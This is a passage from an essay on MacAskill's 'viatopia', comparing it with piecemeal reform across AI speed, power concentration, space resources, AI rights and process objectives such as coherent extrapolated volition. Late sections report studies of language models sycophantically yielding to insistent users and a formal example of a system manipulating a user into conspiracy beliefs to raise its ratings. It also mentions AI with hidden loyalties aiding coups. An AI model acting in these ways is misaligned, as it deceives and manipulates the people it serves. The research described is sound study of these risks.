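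The reforms didn't cause all of the early fall in output, since trade with the Soviet bloc was collapsing and some of the lost output was goods that nobody wanted. It is unclear whether Poland needed to lose so much. China had freed prices gradually, letting farms and factories sell what they produced beyond their quotas at market prices, and its economy grew quickly. But China was much more rural and its government was firmly in control, so Poland might not have been able to do the same. Russia tried something closer to the Polish approach in 1992, and its output fell for most of the decade.

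The Polish reformers therefore took a gamble, but a less reckless one than building an untried utopia, because they could see market economies working in western Europe. They also kept elections, and in 1993 voters replaced the governing parties with former communists and their allies, who kept most of the reforms. The crisis also made the decision easier, because a country with prices rising that fast wasn't giving up a comfortable local peak.

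### When small steps are enough

Small steps work best when institutions have little effect on one another. *Rugged landscapes*, a simulation study of how to put health-care improvements into practice, found that repeated small tests did well on their own when there were few interactions. As interactions increased, it was better to combine the tests with ready-made interventions. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it makes sense, because a ready-made intervention can move an organisation to a very different way of working, which small tests can then improve.

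Even on a rugged landscape, leaving a local peak is a bad bet if people have no idea where to go. Someone at B who jumped to one of the other five arrangements at random would get 4.8 on average, slightly less than they would get by staying. The jump would be a much better bet if they could return to B when the new arrangement turned out worse, because two of the five are improvements.

A gains-only rule can also fail by leading a society to accept the wrong gain. Suppose a seventh arrangement, worth 7, lies on the other side of A, and nobody can ever leave it. The reformer at A would choose it over B, and the society would never reach F. A permanent grant of the Moon's ice might be such a trap, since it could attract investment immediately but rule out better terms later. Popper's case for small reforms and Kelly's case for prototypes cover only steps that people can reverse.

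Changing one institution at a time is also slow. If a reform needs five years to show results and conditions change every year, people learn how well it worked under conditions that no longer hold. In Forethought's essay on viatopia, MacAskill applies his worry about a rapid AI transition to Popper's method as well as to protopia. His own advice to seek higher ground could also leave a society stuck on a local peak, since people who climb the nearest hill for the view may have to come down again to get anywhere better.

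Popper's rule of starting with the most urgent evil works well when problems are separate, as when a doctor treats the sickest patient first. It works less well when solving one problem uses up what people need to solve another. A government might sell its mining rights in space this year to pay for famine relief, and then have nothing left to offer when talks begin on dividing space resources fairly.

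## Is "well placed to improve" too vague to guide decisions?

MacAskill complains that piecemeal reform gives people no way to choose between problems that compete for the same time and money. His critics make much the same complaint about viatopia. Some say the idea is empty, since everyone already wants to be in a good position. Others say that nobody could tell whether a society had reached such a position, or that people aiming at viatopia would do what other reformers would do anyway. These complaints need separate answers, because a target can have a clear meaning even if nobody can measure it, and even a measurable target may not change what people do.

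### Is the idea empty?

In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked whether the idea that people who want a very good future should first reach a stage from which they are likely to get there was a great insight or a trivial one. A harsher reader thought it added little to parents' advice not to put all your chips on the table. MacAskill accepted that viatopia isn't a very substantive idea and said he meant it as a framework for organising people's thinking. Forethought presented his essay as the first in a series, and he left the concrete description of a viatopia for later.

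MacAskill's definition does rule some things out, such as a rich, safe and pleasant society that would almost certainly never come near the best future open to it. Many people would gladly aim for that society, so rejecting it means taking a position. But rejecting it also requires already having some view about how much better other futures would be. MacAskill tries to avoid relying on such a view by looking for goods that would help a society reach almost any goal.

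In a comment on a copy of Forethought's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, he argued, switching to viatopia is useless or even harmful. MacAskill's examples of the teenager's education and the lost travellers' hill suggest an answer, which is that it is often easier to see that something is useful than to know what to use it for.

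The examples make this look easier than it is, because we know how millions of teenagers turned out after going to school, but nobody has watched a society pass through a viatopia. Past utopians also made mistakes about means, not only ends. Soviet planners wanted abundance and scientific knowledge, which are both on MacAskill's list, but they were wrong about which institutions would produce abundance. Mathers's question is therefore hardest to answer for the institutions on the list, such as collective decision procedures, and much easier for a very low risk of catastrophe, which would help almost anyone.

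### Can anyone tell whether a society qualifies?

Governments already measure wealth and health. They would find it much harder to measure whether better arguments win out in public debate because, as Wei Dai points out, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Suppose a country debates whether AI systems can suffer, and over ten years the share of people who believe they can rises from 30% to 70%. People who believed it all along will think the country has listened to reason, while their opponents will think it has been fooled by software that can talk. There is no accepted method of judging philosophical arguments that could settle the disagreement.

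Wei Dai thinks a solution would require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophical reasoning works) so convincing that everyone ends up accepting it. Another difficulty is that people adopt moral positions partly to gain status. Admitting this would lower their status, so they rarely discuss it, and a survey asking how open-minded they are would reveal little. Wei Dai expects AI to make these problems worse, or at least not to reduce them enough.

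MacAskill is more hopeful, and in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* he proposes an independent agency to rate AI models on how well they help users form correct beliefs and make good decisions. It could test whether a model gives sound reasons, detects when it is making things up and avoids statements that are true but misleading. He guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much. The ratings should work well for factual questions, where the right answer eventually becomes known, but they wouldn't help much with the question of whether AI systems can suffer.

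People can sometimes detect bad deliberation without knowing the right conclusion, though. If several citizens' juries hear the same arguments in different orders and reach opposite verdicts, something other than the quality of the arguments is deciding the result. The same is true if people change their minds once they learn which party holds a view. A society that failed such tests would not meet MacAskill's condition, although one that passed them might not meet it either. These tests provide less than Wei Dai asks for, but they would let people compare two ways of running a debate, much as Sen compares two policies without knowing the best possible one.

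### Does it change anyone's advice?

Protopians and people aiming at viatopia both work for wealth, knowledge and safety, so Simon, who proposed markets as a route to viatopia, asked when the two groups would act differently.

One admirer of viatopia had a related worry, that it had no plan comparable to the efforts of people concerned about the dangers of AI, who have founded research groups and lobbied governments. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, tries to supply a plan by asking what AI companies, governments and the public could each do. Companies could show policymakers new systems early as a warning, and develop tools for reasoning and negotiation before customers demand them. Governments could pay for such tools and negotiate treaties on the safe use of AI. Society could slow down dangerous uses of AI and speed up medicine, education and better government.

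Most of these steps depend on persuasion, and Arel relies heavily on the goodwill of the companies' leaders, many of whom signed a set of principles for beneficial AI in 2017. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter doubted that persuasion would work, arguing that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it. The commenter concluded that hoping for a consensus is itself utopian.

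MacAskill published his own recommendations in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* five months before the essay on viatopia. Some concern AI, space and the balance of power. He also wants voting methods that let people express more than a single preferred candidate, and AI tools for forecasting and fact-checking. He wants to prevent catastrophes that would kill billions of people but leave survivors, because these could destroy existing democracies and make the survivors less trusting and cooperative. And he wants thoughtful, humble and emotionally stable people in charge. He warns that he has not vetted these ideas deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

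A protopian would welcome most of this list, and some utopians might too. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, defends a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope and wants artificial general intelligence to help establish the conditions for human flourishing, which sounds a lot like viatopia. Applying the aims to particular decisions helps show whether they differ. The table uses MacAskill's example of an end state, the classical utilitarian's goal of a universe with as much happiness as possible. Neither MacAskill nor Kelly has discussed every case, so some entries are inferences.

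| Decision | Utilitarian end state | Protopia | Viatopia | What viatopia leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up AI to cure disease? | Wait as long as waiting makes the ideal more likely | Probably, since disease is an urgent evil | Slow down at the most dangerous stage | How many present lives a safer transition is worth |
| Concentrate power to reduce risk? | Yes, if the ruler shares the ideal | No, since people couldn't undo it | Usually no | How much extra risk to accept |
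| Claim resources in space? | Yes, before someone wastes them | License one mine and watch the results | Delay large claims | Who should eventually own what |
| Give AI systems rights? | Give whichever rights produce most happiness | Stop clear abuses as they appear | Start the debate early and avoid a permanent settlement | Which rights to give now |
| Build one moral theory into AI? | Yes | No | No | What to build in instead |

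### How fast to develop AI

MacAskill's main example of a decision that protopians would get wrong is how fast to develop AI. AI may be able to end obvious evils such as disease and poverty, so someone who solves the clearest problems first might rush ahead, or at least have no reason to put the risk of losing control of AI above the deaths that AI could prevent. Wiblin objected that a chance of AI killing everyone in the next few years is also an urgent problem. MacAskill replied that this risk is harder to assess, and that protopia still gives people no way to judge which problem matters more.

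People can weigh the two without caring about the long-term future at all. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) does so by counting only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

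In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average if nobody builds superintelligence. If it is built and goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people would live only 60 more years with superintelligence, the limit would fall to about 33%.

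The 97% applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, although about 170,000 people die every day (about 62 million a year, not the 100 million MacAskill gave in the interview). The best delay in these models is usually less than ten years. The longest delays make sense when safety research is fairly slow but still worth having, because very fast progress soon leaves little reason to wait and very slow progress makes waiting less useful. The best delay is also longer if people care less about years far in the future. For many of the models' settings, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

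A rough calculation shows that short delays are easier to justify than an average of 40 remaining years of life suggests. With a constant risk of death, that average means 1 in 40 people die each year. If the risk from AI is 20% now, waiting a year would then improve people's chances only if it reduced that risk to just under 18%. But most people are still far from old age, so only about 0.75% of the world's population currently dies each year. At that rate, reducing the risk to 19.4% would be enough.

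None of this includes future generations. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned a second analysis focused on existential risk but set it aside, and that choosing the best timing overall would mean weighing other considerations too. In 2003 he argued that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make humanity safer. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

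MacAskill's advice on speed is close to Bostrom's. In the interview, he favours slowing down, and perhaps pausing, once AI systems start to automate AI research, because he expects that period to be the fastest and most dangerous. But he opposes a ban on training new models now, because companies that are behind would catch up, everyone could stockpile chips, and progress would jump as soon as somebody broke the ban. He would like better algorithms sooner, so that the critical period arrives while there are fewer chips in the world. Tristan Katz, another commenter on the essay about viatopia, shares MacAskill's concern about the risks but concludes that delay must be the priority.

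So similar aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement about speed, because so much depends on what rival companies and governments would do. Aims matter more in deciding how long a slowdown should last. Suppose another ten years of delay would reduce the risk of a permanently terrible future by one percentage point. Someone who cares mainly about the long term would probably accept the delay, but someone who counts only people now alive would refuse, since several hundred million of them would die during it. MacAskill's list of goods doesn't specify how many of those lives a safer transition is worth.

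He also thinks the leaders of the United States and China would both dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since it might remove them from power. To slow growth, they could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, and each could check whether the other complied. Improvements in software would be much harder to limit, because inspectors can't easily detect a better algorithm.

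### How widely to spread power

MacAskill gave his preference for spreading power widely as an example of advice that some people who worry about existential risk would reject.

*How to Make the Future Better* describes several ways AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, or have loyalties that nobody could detect. A few people might also get exclusive access to systems that could plan a coup or design weapons. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. He would also like democratic allies of the United States to make more of the world's advanced chips, so that no country could develop superintelligence alone.

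Protopians could support all of this, because nobody can correct the mistakes of a ruler whom nobody can remove. MacAskill disagrees with people who think dangerous technology would be safer in fewer hands, but some of his own proposals support their view. One of his ways to slow AI down is to let a single country or coalition get so far ahead that it can stop without being overtaken. He admits that this increases the risk of autocracy, so he prefers a leading country with power divided among several companies, a coalition of democracies or a fully global project.

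*Better Futures*, from Forethought, multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if people survive, and this formula shows what the two sides would need to know. Suppose people have an 80% chance of surviving if power stays spread out, and the future is worth 0.5 on average if they do. The expected value is then 0.40. If concentrating power raises the chance of survival to 95%, it is the better choice only if a surviving future is still worth more than about 0.42, which means a single ruler would have to reduce its value by less than about 16%.

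MacAskill expects a much bigger loss than that. Someone who thinks a ruler would probably take good advice, or give the power back, might expect a smaller one. The definition of viatopia at least makes clear what they disagree about. But they can't look up either number, and a larger difference in survival could reverse the choice.

### Space and AI rights

If nobody agrees on new rules for space, MacAskill expects whoever reaches a resource first to keep it. Besides asking for delay and temporary terms, he proposes rules that take effect only when needed, such as restrictions that begin once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. A new law or treaty could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks negotiators might accept such a clause without much argument, since hardly anyone expects the issue to arise soon.

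A protopian could license a single mine on the Moon and see who gained from it. Someone aiming at viatopia could license the same mine, but would also consider the precedent, because a rule that lets one company keep a few tonnes of ice might later let another company keep an asteroid. This gives Simon one real but modest difference between the two approaches.

Delay also depends on who can get to space. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the country could then "pull up the ladder" and keep rivals out. With such a lead, the United States could enforce a delay for everyone or ignore it. If other countries waited and the United States did not, the delay would produce the concentration of power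 that MacAskill wants to prevent.

Waiting is less neutral on the question of what rights AI systems should have. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so a permanent mistake could affect nearly everyone. He also expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. Paying the systems for their work might give them less reason to seize power, but giving them too many rights too early could make them harder to control. MacAskill says he doesn't have good answers, but he recommends starting public discussion now and extending it from the welfare of AI systems to whether they should be allowed to own property or vote.

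If AI systems can suffer, every year spent discussing their rights leaves more of them unprotected, but if they can't, granting them rights early would give power to things that have no interests. Someone aiming at viatopia should avoid making either choice permanent. This is useful advice for a legislature, but less useful for a company that has to decide this week whether customers may torment a chatbot for fun. A protopian might give the company a more definite answer by suggesting that it let the chatbot end the conversation, because this costs almost nothing and is easy to reverse.

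### One moral theory

Aiming for viatopia differs most clearly from aiming for an end state on whether to build a single moral theory into AI. MacAskill said that someone with a utopian outlook might build classical utilitarianism, or another favourite theory, into an AI and then hand over control. He thinks this would be very bad. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to get it. If he is right, some people at these companies already want something similar to what MacAskill describes.

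But protopians would also refuse to build a single theory into an AI, and so would most people who doubt that they have found the right one. So the case shows that viatopia differs from an end state, but not that it differs from protopia. It also doesn't answer the harder question of what values, or what way of revising them, engineers should give an AI instead.

The five decisions give a limited answer to Simon's question. People aiming at viatopia differ from protopians mainly when a clear benefit now brings an uncertain risk of permanent loss later. When the loss would be obvious to everyone, as with a dictatorship, both groups would try to avoid it.

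### Indicators, thresholds and priorities

People could make viatopia more useful by choosing indicators for the conditions on MacAskill's list. To see whether power is widely spread, they could track the largest share of the world's chips or launch capacity that any one government or company controls. To measure freedom of movement, they could count how many of the people who want to leave a community manage to within a year.

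More of a good thing isn't always better. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) analyses worlds of many communities in terms of how well each community preserves its culture and how easily people and ideas move between communities.

| | Little movement | Much movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Each community locks in its own values | Many ways of life survive and people can choose between them |
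| **Weak cultures** | Culture stagnates everywhere | One culture takes over |

Someone who measured only movement might therefore approve as one culture replaced all the others. Ramsahoye doesn't give either variable a unit, and points out that very little research exists on how such a world would work. People who are judged by an indicator may also learn to satisfy it without providing what it is meant to measure, as Soviet factories did when they were judged by weight and made heavier chandeliers.

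Indicators need thresholds. The one in MacAskill's definition is half the value of a best feasible future, which nobody can calculate, but he has suggested more practical ones elsewhere, such as the 1% rule for the space economy. In the interview he also proposed a panel that might include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with some sceptics, to judge when AI had begun to accelerate its own development dramatically. Governments would then meet to decide what to do. A threshold like this turns a gradual change into a definite event, which makes it harder to keep putting off a decision. It also gives companies an incentive to stay just below the threshold or to argue about where it is.

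People would still need priorities for when the goods on the list conflict. MacAskill puts avoiding a permanently bad future ahead of getting the benefits of AI as soon as possible. This can't be a general rule against irreversible losses, because someone who dies this year of a disease that AI would have cured next year also suffers an irreversible loss. A government could instead set a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe and a maximum share of power for any one group, then develop AI as fast as those limits allowed. If it couldn't meet both limits, it would have to decide which to relax, but it could at least use a calculation like the one about survival and power to see what it was giving up.

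A delegate to the talks on space resources would then have better guidance than a list that supports both mining and waiting. The delegate could accept small commercial mines now, provided that stricter rules took effect once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's or any country controlled more than half of the world's launch capacity. If the forecast for Starship is right, the United States would exceed the launch limit almost immediately, so its delegate would have an obvious reason to ask for a higher one.

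## Can an AI system be given a process of improvement as its goal?

Engineers who refuse to build a single moral theory into an AI system still have to give it some goal. They could give it a fixed goal, which is a set of values that it pursues and never revises, such as maximizing happiness. Or they could give it a process objective, which is a way of revising values. Suppose somebody had built a very powerful AI system in 1800. If its goal had been to enforce the laws of the time, it would have protected slavery for as long as it ran. If its goal had been to do whatever people would approve of after hearing from everyone affected, it might have helped to end slavery, even if its builders owned slaves.

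Designers could make an AI system carry out a process of improvement, perhaps by holding debates and acting on the results. Or they could make it aim at whatever the debates would conclude, so that it held them only when it couldn't predict the conclusion. Once it could, it would act without consulting anyone. Its goal would then be an end state that nobody had described, like the answer Ord expects from the long reflection. A system that had to hold the debates would keep consulting people, but it might also control who spoke and in what order.

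### Yudkowsky's starting procedure

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who knows this and wants to help Fred will want him to have box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI system should treat humanity's moral mistakes the same way, by working out what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together.

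We can easily predict what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was, but predicting what he would want after years of education is much harder. His later wishes might depend on chance, contradict one another, or be so strange that he couldn't understand them now.

The system would therefore act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed. The strength of those wishes would matter as well as the number of people who held them, so a firm preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. The system would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's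 wishes were too chaotic to predict, the system would shut down safely or call a programmer.

Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure. The system would use it to work out what procedure humanity would want instead, which could be a legislature, a constitution or something that isn't an AI at all. For this reason, he rejected an AI that would simply follow each person's own extrapolated wishes. A collective procedure could replace itself with an individual one, but separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules about how their wishes interact. Within two days, he found a similar fault in his own rules about agreement. If people can change a procedure only by compromise, they may never be able to remove the requirement to compromise. He decided to leave such rules out of the starting procedure if they made the procedure too hard to change.

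Yudkowsky also considered letting one broad-minded person look at the predicted outcome and stop the system if it was terrible. But many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A veto would give people of the past power over the future, but without one, a fault in the design might go unnoticed. He left the question open.

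### Where reflection has to converge

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's plan as an example of indirect normativity. Pablo's encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Bostrom thinks people need such an approach because they may not know what they truly want or what is good for them. He also considers telling the system to do whatever is morally right and relying on its superior intelligence to work out what that is.

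Yudkowsky's plan can do much only if different people's wishes move closer together as they learn more. Where they don't, he wants the system to keep several acceptable futures open instead of choosing one, according to a remark quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. This caution can still favor some people over others. Suppose the delegates to the talks on space resources would come to agree that nobody should block access to the Moon, but would never agree on who should own its ice. The system would prevent a blockade but not settle ownership, so the first company to arrive might keep the ice.

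The procedure might also fail to settle on one replacement for itself. Yudkowsky allowed that different starting procedures could lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He accepted this as long as all of them led to a good place to live. But the programmers' first choice would then determine which future people got, even if every later revision followed the rules.

People don't have to agree on what is right to tell a system to do it, but there has to be a right answer, and good reasoning has to lead to it from the system's starting point. If equally good reasoners with different moral intuitions reached different conclusions, the system's answer would depend on the intuitions it had picked up in training. Wei Dai's doubt about whether people can recognise better philosophical arguments would apply to the engineers checking the system's reasoning.

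The essay *coherent extrapolated dreaming* makes the more basic objection that nobody has a theory of what can become wise. A program that imitates a person's social media posts, for example, might produce a thousand years' worth of them without learning anything. To trust an extrapolation, engineers would have to know that they were extrapolating the part of a person that grows wiser, under conditions that let it grow.

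Researchers still use the idea as a standard of comparison. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) compares the extrapolated volition of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus with that of an average person. evhub would probably choose Claude's, but considers it a close call. This is an informal judgement of the model's character, since nobody can calculate either volition.

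### Learning from nine centuries of text

A more modest process objective would have an AI system learn from how human values have changed. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for training methods that try to do this. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, laws and other documents dating from 1221 to 2022, then further trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on the text from each century. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each period.

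The researchers asked each model 5,104 questions and sorted its answers into 19 dimensions, covering moral rules, social morality, values and general outlook. This gave each model a profile of 19 numbers. They compared profiles using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the numbers in two profiles are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

In the tests, an AI system moves through the nine centuries in order. At each step, it learns from the preferences of that century's historical model. The three tasks differ in what they score:

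- **Following** adds up the system's similarity to each century's model at the time. A system does well by keeping up.
- **Predicting** also compares the system with the models of other centuries, and gives more weight to the later ones.
- **Co-evolving** lets the system's outputs change the historical model, which trains on them. The researchers then score the historical model in the same way as they score the system in the prediction task.

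To apply the weighting, the researchers take the system's best match for each century with that century or any later one, then add up these matches. The table shows the result for two invented systems at a single step in a history of only three centuries.

| | Similarity to century 1 | Century 2 | Century 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking system | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6 |
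| Forward-looking system | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7 |

Each system matches one century very closely. The forward-looking system's best match counts all three times because it is with the last century, while the backward-looking system's counts only once because it is with the first.

Qiu and colleagues tried two simple approaches. One retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. The other extrapolates, assuming that preferences will keep changing as they have been. If support for some answer had risen from 0.2 to 0.4 in a century, extrapolating two centuries ahead would mean training the system as if support would reach 0.8. They combined each approach with two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the system to give answers that score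 well with that model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the system directly on the preferences.

| Task | Training method | Best score from retraining | Best score from extrapolating two centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | RLHF | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Following | DPO | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Predicting | RLHF | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Predicting | DPO | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Co-evolving | RLHF | 38.6 | Failed |
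| Co-evolving | DPO | 36.7 | 39.0 |

The scores for different tasks aren't comparable, because they add up different numbers of similarities. Retraining with DPO, which makes no predictions, got the highest score for prediction. With RLHF, extrapolation did better on the first two tasks, partly because its performance was less likely to collapse suddenly. On the third, it damaged the system so badly that the system could no longer follow instructions, and the researchers couldn't score it.

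Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and found that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent. If the models for neighbouring centuries are too alike, a system can resemble the next century just by resembling the present one, which might explain why retraining predicted so well. The models also started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on a great deal of modern text.

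### Are later values better?

The researchers describe their approach as strictly value-neutral because they don't decide in advance which direction counts as progress. But a system scores higher on prediction and co-evolution the more closely it matches the beliefs of later centuries, whatever those beliefs were. Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, the Atlantic slave trade grew enormously, and Europeans developed racial doctrines to defend it. If the questions had covered those doctrines, a fifteenth-century system that anticipated them would have scored higher for the eighteenth century than one that rejected them.

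It is plausible that the whole period from 1221 to 2022 shows moral progress despite such reversals, but we are judging the period by values that it produced. People in a society that had slowly become crueller might also look back and think their ancestors were wrong. Nearly all the text is in English too, so the tests can't show whether other societies moved in the same direction.

Kitcher's account of moral progress suggests scoring a change in values by why it happened instead of when. A system would get credit if people changed their minds after listening to someone they had ignored, but not if a government had silenced the opposition. This would be a better test, but somebody would have to judge why people changed their minds.

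Later researchers have measured something similar in conversations. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) examines how language models behave when a user disagrees with them about a contested moral question. Its score distinguishes a model that changes its position because of a new argument or evidence from one that gives in to an insistent user. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view and scored low for revising their views on principle. The researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a principled reason. Qiu, meanwhile, went on to co-write *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which studies what happens when chatbots learn people's opinions and repeat them back.

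### When the AI changes the person it serves

A system that follows people's changing values may also be able to change those values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its model, a person's state of mind determines how they rate the system's actions, and those actions can alter that state of mind.

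In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing rates 0, showing him two theories gives the same total as doing nothing, and showing him three gives a total of 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, and he will end up satisfied with it even though he originally didn't want to see conspiracy theories.

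Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals such a system might have. The table shows how each applies to Bob when he doesn't yet believe in conspiracies.

| Goal | Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | The system converts him if it plans far enough ahead |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | It converts him, even in a single step |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | It leaves him alone |
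| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have given had the system never acted | It leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how he develops | It leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, with no thought for later | It leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of Bob that the designers choose | This depends on which version they choose |
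| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible version of Bob must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | It leaves him alone |

The first two goals are simple process objectives, since they change as Bob's values change. Both give the system a reason to make him easier to please. Initial reward is a fixed goal, and it protects Bob in this example. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him that way, and would convert him again if he ever recovered.

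The other goals that protect Bob also have drawbacks. Under natural shifts or the constrained goal, the system can't help him become wiser than he would have been without it. A myopic system may show people misleading headlines that they click on now and resent later. Unambiguous desirability rules out any action that some possible version of Bob would consider worse than doing nothing, and in this example that leaves doing nothing as the only policy.

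Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, because it gives authority to one idealised version of each person. In principle, this removes the reason to convert Bob, because the system would predict what he would want if he knew more, and turning the real Bob into a conspiracy theorist wouldn't change that prediction. But this holds only if the system extrapolates from a record of Bob made before it began to influence him, and such a record leaves out anything he later learns for himself. If the system updates the record every year, it has a reason to influence him again. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still working on a related problem, which was that the system's decisions would shape the same future people whose wishes it was trying to predict.

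We can't tell from the formal model which influence is bad, either. Suppose Bob is a schoolboy, and the system gives him mathematics lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first lesson and rates it at −100, but it gives him a taste for the subject, and he rates every later lesson at +100. The numbers are the same as before, yet many people would want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, and conclude that designers may not be able to determine the right goal from the formal model alone. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's preferences should count as that person changes.

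### Specifications that stay open

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the main danger is specifications of an AI system's values that no longer change. For example, engineers might train an assistant to get a user's consent before doing anything important, and define consent as explicit approval. Years later, users have grown attached to the assistant and approve things they would once have refused. They have consented by the old definition, although they may no longer be choosing freely. Training the assistant on more recent approvals wouldn't help, because users may not have given those freely either.

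Spizzirri counts a system as closed if neither its target nor the concepts it uses to interpret that target can change through its own operation. By this standard, retraining a model every month only replaces one fixed target with another. An open system would continuously revise its target and concepts through contact with people and the results of its actions. Spizzirri accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise, and applies the argument only to systems that act on their own and change the world around them.

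The paper also considers whether engineers should specify a procedure instead of a set of values. Spizzirri replies that philosophers disagree about the right procedure, and that data about how people behave cannot settle who is correct. This objection works well against a procedure that nobody can change, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's, which could replace itself. The objection also applies to open systems, because engineers would have to decide whom such a system listens to and how much a conversation may change it.

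The values of open systems may also drift. Suppose users reward an open system for comforting lies, and it gradually comes to think honesty means telling people what makes them feel better. Somebody has to decide whether this is moral development or corruption, and they can't use the system's new idea of honesty to do so. Spizzirri acknowledges that open systems could develop values far from ours or be manipulated, and proposes watching them develop, as psychologists watch children and notice when something goes wrong. But psychologists know what a healthy adult is like, and nobody has seen a well-developed AI system of this kind. Spizzirri also points out that the rules for monitoring might themselves become fixed, and leaves that problem unsolved.

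*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes a more limited proposal, to treat alignment as continuing interpretation. Engineers often train models on pairs of answers, with the better one labelled. Razeghi cites research by Buyl and colleagues showing that in many of these pairs, the written principles conflict or don't favour either answer. If someone asks a model how to fast for ten days, for example, helpfulness may favour one answer and avoiding harm another. Whoever labels the pair has to choose, and the label doesn't record the reason.

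Razeghi wants developers to treat these choices more like court rulings, recording their reasons so that other people can examine the choices and reverse them. The written principles could stay the same while their application improved. Courts can drift too, as one questionable ruling becomes the basis for the next. But a record of reasons would at least let outsiders see when the choices had started to favor comfort over honesty, which they might never notice in a system that just adjusted to its users' reactions.

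### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave and why. Anthropic writes that humanity doesn't have to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, "but we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". This is close to MacAskill's reason for preferring viatopia to a finished ideal. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the present period.

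Anthropic leaves it to people to revise Claude's values and asks Claude not to get in their way, rather than asking it to work out humanity's extrapolated wishes and act on them. This limits the damage if Claude's values are wrong, since people can notice and retrain it. It helps less if the people retraining it are wrong. An AI system that accepts every correction from its developer would also accept one that made it worse, so the arrangement relies on somebody being able to correct the developer.

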